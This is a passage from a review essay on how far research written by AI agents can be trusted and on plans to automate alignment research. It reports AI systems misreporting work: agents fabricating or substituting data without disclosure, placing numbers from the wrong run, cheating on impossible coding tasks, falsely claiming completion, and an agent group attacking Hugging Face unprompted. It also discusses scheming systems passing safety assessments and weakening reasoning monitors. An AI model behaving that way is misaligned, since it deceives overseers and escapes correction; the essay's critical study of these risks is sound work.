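In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, the philosopher Duede (2022) uses this kind of separation to explain how scientists can be justified in believing ideas they found with a neural network, even though nobody can follow how a large network reaches its outputs. Duede notes that scientists often use the network only to find an idea, then justify the idea "by means distinct from those used to produce it". In that case, the network's opacity doesn't weaken the justification.

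His best example comes from the mathematics of knots. Researchers suspected a link between a knot's geometry and an algebraic number called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements, and it was right about 78 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Three measurements contributed most to its accuracy. The mathematicians combined them into a quantity called the slope and guessed how it was related to the signature. They found counterexamples, revised the guess, and proved that

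|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume × (injectivity radius)⁻³,

where c is a constant and the injectivity radius measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes. The proof doesn't mention the network, so it would be equally good if the idea had come from somewhere else.

Duede's other example is less clear-cut. A network predicted where earthquake aftershocks would occur with a score of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for existing theory, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers then found three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. Duede argues that the resulting theory is justified because it fits known physics and predicts better than the old one. But the researchers chose these quantities because they matched the network's output. To make the justification fully independent of the network, they would need to test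 the theory on earthquakes that played no part in that choice.

The argument doesn't apply when the network's output is itself the finding. Duede gives protein folding as an example. If biologists use a predicted structure for a protein that nobody can measure, they have no separate justification for it. He thinks past accuracy usually isn't enough justification by scientific standards, and that only understanding the network's reasoning could provide what is missing. This seems too strict for familiar proteins, where blind tests such as CASP give good reason to trust a prediction, but his worry is justified for a protein unlike any in those tests.

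## Research claims written by AI scientists

A research paper rests on several claims, whereas a predicted protein structure is a single claim that one good measurement can settle. Research involves choosing a question, choosing a method, collecting data, analysing them and generalising from the result. A mistake at any stage can invalidate the conclusion, even if the paper reads well. If each stage is sound in 90 per cent of papers and mistakes are independent, all five are sound in only 59 per cent.

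AI scientist systems are programs built on language models that carry out most or all of these stages and then write the paper. They are fast and cheap. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, report that one early system, The AI Scientist, produced papers for about $15 each, and that another, FARS, wrote 100 papers in 228 hours, an average of about 2.3 hours per paper. A referee would need far longer than that to rerun a paper's experiments.

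In *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, Mo (2026) points out that readers of an ordinary paper can ask its human author to justify a step, and that an author who invents an answer risks their career. An AI agent has no career to lose, and its account of its reasoning may not match what it did. Mo therefore wants research tools to record every prompt, output and decision automatically. Most developers do not yet publish such records. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 research systems and found that 83 per cent came with their code, but only 38 per cent with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

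### A correct result with the wrong physics

Eulig's *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), the study of muons and electrons discussed earlier, shows how a false explanation can pass a held-out test. Three agents compared the share of light that arrived in roughly the first quarter of each event's own time span, and wrongly concluded that electrons produce the sharper first burst. At 10 metres, this share was higher for electrons in new events too, so the rule passed held-out validation.

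The real cause was the number of photons. At that distance, a typical electron event had 114 photons and a typical muon event had 14. Among so many photons, a few usually arrive very late and lengthen the time span. For example, if nearly all the light from an electron event arrives within 10 nanoseconds but one photon arrives after 60, the first quarter of the span lasts 15 nanoseconds and contains almost all the light. A muon event without a late photon might span 20 nanoseconds, so its first quarter lasts only 5 and contains less of the light. At 25 metres, both particles produced about four photons per event, and the difference disappeared.

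Eulig exposed the mistake by calculating a better measure from the same events, the share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. It averaged 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons, so muons have the sharper burst. This check works only when somebody already knows the better measure, which is unlikely for a new question.

Eulig's other check needs only the agent's own explanation. The checker works out what the explanation predicts under a condition the agent did not use as evidence, then compares that prediction with the simulator's output under that condition. This caught the other four of the seven faulty explanations. An agent that handles one claim honestly can still mishandle the next. In one of those four runs, the agent correctly rejected a false hint that Eulig had planted in the prompt, but then defended its own rule by claiming that muon light spreads over 10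 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own results at 10 metres showed a spread of 6.7 nanoseconds.

Telling agents to challenge their own conclusions did not reliably prevent faulty explanations. None of the five Claude runs with such instructions produced one, but both runs with Google's Gemini 2.5 models did. Eulig designed the two checks after finding the seven cases, so catching all seven does not show how often the checks would catch new ones. An explanation that passes the checks can still be wrong, because it may fail under a condition nobody has tried.

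### Test scores that influence the choice of results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for four kinds of bad practice in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task in which a program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes. The underlying models could not have seen this task in training.

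The most serious problem was how the systems chose among their own experiments. Researchers normally use validation data to choose between methods, and use separate test data only once, for the final score. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the experiment with the worst training and validation scores to choosing it in 49 per cent of 200 trials. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent. A test score used to select a result is too high on average, for the same reason that the top prediction in a long list of candidates is too high.

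To find out whether the systems trained on test data, Luo and colleagues mislabelled 20 or 30 per cent of the test cases. A method trained and tested properly should then score no more than about 80 or 70 per cent. The researchers found no training on test data, but in 4 of 20 runs The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 97 per cent or more. It had replaced the supplied data with a subset or with data it had made up, and it did not disclose this in some of its papers.

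The systems also chose datasets and measures for poor reasons. When Agent Laboratory could pick from 20 datasets, it took the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it made a choice, however the list was ordered. The AI Scientist v2 picked from the easiest datasets in 47 per cent of its choices when the prompt gave the best existing score for each dataset, and in 18 per cent when it did not. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system deliberately reported the more flattering of two measures. Agent Laboratory's choice of measure depended largely on which came first in the prompt.

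Readers of the finished papers would have missed most of these flaws. Luo and colleagues asked another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect them in sets of projects, half of which were flawed. It was right 51 per cent of the time when given only the paper, which is about as good as guessing. Its accuracy rose to 74 per cent with the logs and code, though it still flagged 30 per cent of the sound projects.

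Both research systems are now old, but selective reporting has continued. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 test, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the effect of selection beyond what the rules allowed.

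### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied papers from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, for which nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 recent papers in the physical and computational sciences. An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave only 21 of the 135 papers a pass for research integrity, and none met all its criteria. Typically, the paper did not quite match the work done. For example, one reported 400 rounds of training, but the logs recorded 320.

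Alfaqeeh and colleagues then compared 256 numbers from 18 of these papers with the agents' files. After excluding settings and extraction errors, they found support for 158 numbers and no support for 53. Of those 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score came from the older method that the new one was meant to beat. Others reported a standard deviation as a mean, or one run's result as an average over several. The remaining six numbers had no source in the files, though they may have come from calculations that the agent did not save. The proportions may differ in other tests. An earlier benchmark, MLR-Bench, reported fabricated or invalid results in about 80 per cent of the cases inspected.

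If most wrong numbers in a paper appear in the files but are reported in the wrong place, searching the files for a number is a poor check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. It accepts a number only if the words and labels overlap enough and slightly altered versions of the number match less well. They compared the program with Claude Opus 5.5 on 129 numbers that had not been used to tune either.

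| Check | Supported numbers accepted (of 94) | Unsupported numbers accepted (of 35) |
|---|---|---|
| The number appears somewhere in the files | 94 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 | 11 |
| The matching program | 51 | 6 |
| Claude and the program both accept | 51 | 1 |

Claude accepted every supported number that the program accepted, but the two made mostly different mistakes, so requiring both to agree left only one wrongly accepted number. People would still have to check 43 supported numbers that the pair did not accept. A rejection by the program is therefore weak evidence that a number is wrong. An acceptance shows where the number came from, but the experiment behind it may still be badly designed.

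When Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran the program on 99 papers, it accepted an average of 76 per cent of the numbers from the GPT-6 Astra agent and 8 to 17 per cent of those from each agent outside OpenAI. They attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, but part of it must arise because Astra's files were easier for the program to match. In the hand-checked sample, the program recognised at most about half of the supported numbers. At that rate, it could not have accepted 76 per cent of Astra's numbers even if all of them were supported.

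### AI ideas before and after the work

A research idea can also fail when somebody tries it. Kong and colleagues list this as a recurring weakness of AI-generated research. The main evidence comes from two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford University. In the first, which involved more than 100 language technology researchers, experts rated AI-generated ideas more novel than human ones but somewhat less feasible.

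In the second study, 43 researchers were each randomly assigned an idea written by either an expert or an AI. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures (novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality), and the AI ideas lost their earlier lead. Because the assignment was random, differences in skill between the researchers are unlikely to explain the result.

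The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap may have changed. Still, rating an untried idea means predicting how the work will turn out, and these predictions were too favourable to the AI. An idea may look original only because others considered it, saw that it would not work, and never tried it.

### The same problem five times

Repeating a run shows whether an agent has a method that works or found the answer by luck. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude's bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) describes a benchmark of 99 questions about real biological data. The answers come from recorded facts about the samples, such as which gene an experimenter had switched off, so they don't depend on anyone's interpretation. Up to five experts tried each question, and 76 questions were solved by at least one expert and 23 by none. The models tried every question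 five times.

On the 76 questions that people could solve, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77 per cent of attempts. Of the questions it solved at least once, it solved 86 per cent at least four times out of five. On the 23 harder questions, it was right in 23.5 per cent of attempts. Of the harder questions it solved at least once, it solved only 44 per cent at least four times and another 44 per cent only once or twice. These last two percentages imply that it solved just nine of the harder questions, so they are rough. Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that also wrote this part of the analysis, was right in 30 per cent of attempts on the harder questions and was also less consistent on them than on the easier ones.

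Counting a question as solved after one success in five attempts can be misleading. A model with a 30 per cent chance of success on each attempt has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five, but only a 3 per cent chance of succeeding four times or more. Someone who runs the model once will probably get a wrong answer.

Users have good reason to distrust an answer that changes from run to run. A stable answer is more promising, but these figures show only how often correct answers recurred. A model can also repeat a wrong answer, and three of Eulig's agents independently arrived at the same faulty rule.

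### Claims that laboratories tested

Laboratory experiments have supported some AI-generated hypotheses. In 2025 Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés of Imperial College London asked it why certain pieces of DNA, which need viruses to carry them between bacteria, turn up in so many bacterial species. His team had already found the answer but not published it. The pieces of DNA take tails from several kinds of virus, and different tails let them enter different bacteria. The co-scientist ranked this explanation first after two days.

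Penadés's team had already finished the experiments that confirmed the AI's hypothesis, so the AI could not have influenced them. The experiments also supported the explanation itself, which many laboratory tests don't do. The dispute is about how far the AI had to go beyond what it had read. *New Scientist* reported that the AI's input included a 2023 paper by the same team, which had already described these pieces of DNA taking tails from viruses. The remaining step, from taking tails to taking them from several kinds of virus, was much smaller than the original question suggests. The earlier paper doesn't make the biology less true, but it makes the case weaker evidence that the AI can solve problems far from its sources.

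Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, suggested that the glaucoma drug ripasudil might treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Luo and colleagues explain that human researchers do the laboratory experiments in Robin's cycle of hypotheses and tests. FutureHouse's own team found that the drug made retinal cells in a dish clear away more debris, but nobody had shown that it would help patients. In a further experiment, cells treated with a related drug made more of a protein that pumps out fat, which hints at how such drugs might work but doesn't prove it.

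The developers of Kosmos, a later system, had outside scientists judge 102 statements from its reports, and the scientists found 79 per cent of them accurate. Accuracy was 86 per cent for statements based on data analysis, but only 58 per cent for those that combined or interpreted findings. Readers can reasonably be more confident in such a report's data analyses than in its explanations of the results.

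Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 2026) that AI agents had searched DNA data and found a group of enzymes near repeated sequences. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), about 950 agents took part, the enzymes come from viruses that infect bacteria, and human scientists did all the laboratory work. The enzymes' function is still unknown. The scientists who did the tests worked for Anthropic, and the report had not been peer reviewed when Bot Mutiny wrote about it.

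Others dispute that the discovery was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that a biologist at the University of Copenhagen said he and his colleagues had told Claude about their research, and that Anthropic's finding matched their work. According to Bot Mutiny, the team had studied the enzymes for four years. If information from those conversations reached the agents, they did not make the discovery independently. The Copenhagen team's work would still support the existence of the enzymes, so it may strengthen Anthropic's observation even though it weakens the company's claim to priority.

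### Review by a model and checks outside it

Since people can't read every AI-written paper closely, developers often have another model review them. A model's verdicts can be consistent without being right. GPT-6 Astra graded every paper in Into the Unknown four times, and all four grades agreed on 90 per cent of the individual criteria. But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 of the papers with Claude Opus 5.5, it passed 12 on integrity, while Astra had passed six. Claude was most lenient relative to Astra on papers by Anthropic's agents, though the difference could be due to chance. Nobody settled the disagreements by hand, so the comparison doesn't show which model was more accurate.

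A reviewing model also tends to check only part of the work. Astra checked two or three headline numbers in a typical paper, and an agent can get those right while the rest are hard to trace. Reviewing models from the same family may accept the same plausible mistake, and a more fluent explanation can make this more likely. Ding and colleagues cite ChemCrow, an early chemistry system whose developers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

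Running a simulator under a new condition, taking a new measurement, or having a laboratory with no stake in the result repeat the experiment adds evidence that the author and reviewer could not produce by argument alone. Eulig's simulator, however, can refute a claim about simulated light, but only a real detector can reveal whether the simulator models the ice wrongly. Repeating an experiment under the same conditions tests the observation much more than the explanation. To test the explanation, the laboratory has to measure a case in which a rival explanation predicts a different result.

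Few AI research systems include this kind of outside check. Ding and colleagues counted nine systems that ran the whole cycle of proposing, testing and revising without human help. Only one used an externally validated measurement within the cycle, and that system predates language-model agents.

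## Plans to automate alignment research, and the objection that errors may go unseen

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and leading AI companies hope that AI will do much of this research. Outside checks are harder in alignment research than in chemistry or biology, because the most important question is how a new system will behave once it can do serious harm, and nobody can safely test that.

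### Using each generation of AI to check the next

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a simplified version of the plan. Developers first satisfy themselves that an AI system, Agent 0, is not scheming (pursuing hidden goals). Many copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers on ways to align a more capable system, Agent 1. They finish with an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, the developers release Agent 1, which joins the team that assesses Agent 2. People do less of the research in each round. The developers hope that each step up in capability is small enough for the older system to handle.

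Each assessment must also cover whether people will be able to judge the new agent's research well enough to assess the next agent. Small risks add up over successive assessments. If each of ten assessments had an independent 1 per cent chance of wrongly passing a scheming system, the chance of at least one such mistake would be nearly 10 per cent.

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, proposed automating alignment research in 2022. He thought that people might never solve the whole alignment problem alone, but could build a "minimum viable product", an AI aligned and capable enough to speed up the research. In 2023 OpenAI turned this into a programme called Superalignment. According to the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), its goal was to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years.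 OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024 but still pursues automated alignment research.

In September, Cawley (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* that OpenAI had a system for menial research tasks. In *An Alien Mind*, published the same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote about the difficulty of keeping increasingly capable AI aligned. Mowshowitz (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but has more urgent priorities, namely automated alignment research and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Mowshowitz takes Pachocki's essay to mean that he is ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers.

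Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, describes a similar hope with less confidence. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will find the solution while they are rapidly improving.

Carlsmith explains why developers might feel they have little choice but to automate alignment research. If AI greatly speeds up work on capabilities while safety research still depends on a small number of people, those people will probably run out of time. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this speedup in capabilities work is already happening. He says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation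 of AI.

### Starting with work that experiments can check

Carlsmith's distinction between experimental science and conceptual work, discussed earlier, is part of an argument for automating alignment research in stages. Some alignment work aims to improve a score, such as how often a model cheats on its tasks. Much of the rest is ordinary experimental science. For example, researchers found that language models became misaligned after being trained on insecure code. People still have to interpret such a result, but they can test their interpretations with further experiments. They can also examine a model's internals and rerun it as often as they like, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

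Other alignment research is conceptual, such as working out what could go wrong with systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith excludes theories that make testable predictions from this category, even major conceptual advances like Einstein's theory of relativity.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental work first, then using it to improve how people judge conceptual work. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and measure whether AI help lets those people find the mistakes. AI agents could design and run many such experiments.

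Automating alignment research may look circular, since building an AI that does conceptual research might itself require conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that people could probably build an AI physicist without doing much new physics. The first automated researchers also need to be only as good as the best human experts, so people would not have to judge superhuman work at the start. Companies that want AI to do biology or physics face many of the same difficulties in judging its results, so they will spend money on solving them.

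This is a reasonable case for automating much of the work. But Carlsmith accepts that one important part stays conceptual. Somebody has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one judgement about whether a system is safe enough to use, and the main objections concern that step.

### Why good test results still need an argument

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have asked how much experiments can contribute. They distinguish three main levels of automation:

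1. People write the method for producing safe AI, and an AI fills in the details.
2. An AI invents the method, and people judge it only by testing the systems it produces.
3. An AI invents the method, and people check its reasoning as well as the test results.

At the fourth level, people trust the AI to know when it is right. The second level is attractive because nobody has to understand the AI's method, but the institute's researchers argue that it reduces to the first.

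Suppose an AI invents a training method, and the resulting system passes every test, including honeypots, which are staged situations designed to tempt a misaligned system into misbehaving. The results are good evidence of safety only if a dangerous system would probably have failed at least one test. That claim needs an argument that covers the AI doing the research, its tools and the tests together. This combination is itself a method for producing safe AI, and people designed it, so they need the same kind of safety argument as if they had written the training method themselves.

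The developers might reply that although their tests are imperfect, the AI won't search hard enough to find and exploit the flaws. They would then need an argument about how much searching is too much.

Automation can still be useful, because an AI could do years of work in weeks and the human argument might be a good one. The third level avoids the collapse, but people would then have to judge the AI's own reasoning, preferably by standards they set in advance. The institute's researchers also suggest looking for a simpler arrangement that the same safety argument covers. It would be easier to analyse and might work with a weaker, less dangerous AI.

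### Five premises

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the same institute, ask what could go wrong even if none of the research agents is scheming. A scheming agent might sabotage its work or hold back its best ideas, but they set this possibility aside. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next system, because the developers would know that they had failed. Their concern is a safety assessment that looks convincing and is wrong. The argument has five main premises:

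1. Researchers cannot measure alignment directly, so they have to measure proxies for it.
2. Deciding what the proxies imply is a task on which human judgement is systematically wrong.
3. Reviewers are especially likely to miss the errors that AI researchers make.
4. The pieces of evidence share weaknesses, so together they are worth less than they seem.
5. A wrong assessment could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error.

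### Proxies for alignment

Researchers can't give an advanced system the means to cause a disaster and wait to see whether it does. They use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately trained to misbehave. They then have to judge how far the results apply to the real system. In capabilities research, by contrast, developers can usually measure what they want, so they can train a model, test it, adjust the training and repeat.

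The proxies have at least become much more realistic. Amodei writes that slowing down AI in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can do both, so experiments on them are far more informative.

That is a good reason to expect progress, but researchers would still be studying the current system to judge the next one. Bowkis and colleagues point out that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning. A method that relies on this could fail on a more advanced system. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Pachocki already thinks monitoring written reasoning is becoming less effective.

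### Judgements that experts get wrong

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success. Fuzzy tasks require judgement, and experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, which anyone can do even if they can't explain how. The second premise is about hard-to-supervise tasks, on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

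Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the ether, a substance that nineteenth-century physicists thought must carry light waves. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. They could correct the mistake because their ideas were testable, whereas researchers in fields such as psychology, where firm tests are harder, correct their mistakes less reliably.

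Even work that looks crisp can contain such judgements. An agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to create and how to interpret the model's responses. Later, agents may also invent the measures of alignment, and a flaw in a measure would affect all the research that relies on it.

Leike is more optimistic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. This has been proved for some mathematical problems, but not for judgements about future AI systems. A better reply is that any plan, even one that uses no AI, depends on people recognising good alignment research. Carlsmith considers this argument but notes that people usually also have reason to believe a human colleague was honestly trying to get the work right, and they may lack such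 evidence about an AI. Alignment researchers also disagree about which existing human work is good.

Another reply is to choose problems that don't depend on such judgements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to reduce known failures such as deception. They answer Bowkis and colleagues that a benchmark measures whether a fix works in their setting, so errors in human judgement matter less. This is convincing for comparing fixes, but people still had to choose the benchmarks, and they would have to decide what a high score implies about a much stronger system. The second premise therefore seems right about the safety assessment, but too pessimistic about much of the daily work that leads up to it.

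### Errors that reviewers miss

Human researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI researchers' mistakes to be harder to find. One reason is that AI makes mistakes that would not occur to a person. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model taking the test could see the name. Another reason is that developers train AI systems on human approval, which removes only the errors that people notice.

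Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in a large body of research, and reviewers notice 90 of them. The developers then train the AI on the reviewers' verdicts until it makes only ten errors that reviewers notice, but it still makes the ten that they miss. Although the total has fallen from 100 to 20, reviewers now catch only half of the errors instead of 90%, and they may feel more confident because they find so few.

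The number of hidden errors has not risen in this example, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI research might contain more errors after review than comparable human research. For that to happen, training would have to create new hidden errors, perhaps by rewarding persuasive accounts of weak results, or the AI would have to start with more of them. Both are possible, but the argument doesn't establish either.

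They also cite figures from the developers' own tests. When a coding task was impossible, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Newer models have since replaced both. The figures show that models sometimes misreport their work. But developers could measure these rates because this kind of cheating is fairly easy to detect, so the figures don't show how many subtler errors go unnoticed.

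The volume of automated research makes review even harder. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise. Reviewers who are short of time tend to trust automated work too readily. Eventually, the correct argument for a system's safety might rely on concepts that no human reviewer understands.

Carlsmith suggests that evidence about how the AI produced its research could make up for weak review. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. An employer whose code checks catch only honest mistakes can still rely on them if there is good evidence that the programmer isn't hiding anything. Such evidence works well against deliberate deception but less well against errors that training has left behind, because an AI sincerely trying to do good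 research could still make them.

A more practical answer is to measure how many errors the reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. The second team's success rate would be useful, although planted errors may be easier to find than errors that remain after training.

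### Ten studies with one shared assumption

The fourth premise holds even if every study is competent. Suppose ten studies all report that a new system is safe. Each would report this with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.4 if it is dangerous. Before the studies, the developers think the system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous.

If the studies are independent, each report of "safe" multiplies the odds of danger by 0.4/0.8, or one half. After ten reports, the odds are

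(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1024,

so the probability of danger has fallen from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

Now suppose that all ten studies rely on one assumption, which has a 10 per cent chance of being false. If it is false, the studies can't distinguish a safe system from a dangerous one, and each reports "safe" with probability 0.8 either way. The odds of danger after ten reports are then

0.9 × 1/1024 + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

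which corresponds to a probability of about 9 per cent. That is roughly ninety times as high as before.

| Studies that report "safe" | Probability of danger if independent | Probability of danger with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 5 | 3% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the danger. Testing the assumption would help far more. If the developers could reduce the chance that it is false from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the danger remaining after the original ten studies would be about 1.1 per cent. They could also base five studies on one assumption and five on another. If each assumption had an independent 10 per cent chance of being false, the remaining danger would be about 1.6 per cent.

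Bowkis and colleagues give a realistic example of such an assumption: all ten papers might rely on the persona selection model, a theory in which training mostly selects which of many possible characters a language model will play. Studies can also share weaknesses because copies of the same AI wrote them, or because their reviewers have the same biases. Some weaknesses might appear suddenly. If the next system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once.

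Engineers who write safety arguments for other technologies already have methods for handling shared assumptions, including diagrams that show how the probabilities of different claims depend on each other. Human research has shared assumptions too, so the problem isn't new. But these methods work only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. A team that overlooked the shared assumption in the example would do the calculation correctly and still report a danger of 0.1 per cent. Asking an AI to choose a few key papers would simplify the calculation, but the team would then have to trust its choice.

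### No safe second try

Drug developers also depend on proxies, fallible judgement and studies with shared weaknesses, and most of the drugs they test in people fail. This is tolerable because trials reveal many failures while the damage is still limited. Doctors saw the harm from the antibody TGN1412 within hours, and only six volunteers were harmed. The painkiller rofecoxib harmed many more people, but Merck could still withdraw it. Neither drug could deliberately appear safe during trials or resist being withdrawn, as an AI might.

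A scheming AI might do both. If an assessment wrongly passed such an AI, the AI could behave well until it was in a position to cause a catastrophe. It would also help assess its successor. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that alignment research lacks the safe feedback that other sciences use to correct their mistakes, so AI researchers would have to get the hardest judgements right the first time.

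Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* rejects this conclusion for early human-level systems. It argues that developers can catch and fix misalignment even if they can't solve alignment. Under its proposal, developers would prioritize safeguards that let them correct course after building or even deploying a misaligned model, so they could still recover from a mistaken assessment.

Recent events support this reply for the systems of 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Outside investigators were able to study the attack, and companies could learn from it. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over much of the internet. The fifth premise therefore looks too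 strong for current systems but becomes more plausible as systems become harder to stop.

### A waiting period between generations

Carlsmith counts lack of time among the most serious threats to the plan, even if automated alignment research works well. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed principles for legislation that include a speed limit on self-improvement. According to the details quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

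Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. In Lifland's model, a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, though this estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic has promised to try a wait of 14 days, which Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers hopelessly inadequate. Over six further generations, these waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

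Waiting would give people a chance to find problems before a new model helps to build its successor. But as worded, the proposal restricts only capabilities work, so a company could still use the new model for alignment research from the first day. The benefit also depends on how researchers use the time. In the ten-study example, two more months of similar studies would leave the danger at about 9 per cent, while spending them testing the shared assumption might reduce it considerably.

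## What automated alignment researchers have achieved, and how far their results carried over

In two studies, published in April and August 2026, Anthropic tried to automate the part of alignment research that experiments can check. It used automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyse alignment experiments by themselves. The agents worked on problems with a numerical score and raised it substantially in both studies. But the models that people most need to align don't exist yet, so a method the agents find is useful mainly if it also works on data and models that they did not use to develop it.

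### A strong student with a weak teacher

The April study was about weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from examples labeled by a weaker model, and some of the labels are wrong. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI more capable than they are. Researchers hope to find training methods that let the strong model learn what the weak model gets right without copying its mistakes.

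Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the same student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that is right 70 per cent of the time has a PGR of 0.5. A student no better than its teacher has a PGR of 0.

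The teacher in this study had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Their task was to pick the better of two replies in a chat. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. They shared their findings and code, and a server scored their predictions without giving them the correct labels. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97. In the example above, the student would be right 79.4 per cent of the time with the agents' method and 64.6 per cent with the researchers' best one.

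The agents needed some direction to get this far. Each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents without these suggestions soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human PGR.

The figure of 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and so chose methods by their scores on the test data. Results on other data are better evidence of how well the methods work.

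### From chat to mathematics, code and Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks, judging whether answers to mathematics problems and computer code were correct. They could adjust a method's settings but not its design. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on code. It relied heavily on the judgements the student made before training, which were much weaker for code.

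A third test used Claude Sonnet 4, a model that Anthropic had released to the public, and Anthropic's own training system. The method in this test works as follows:

1. Ask the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans towards one.
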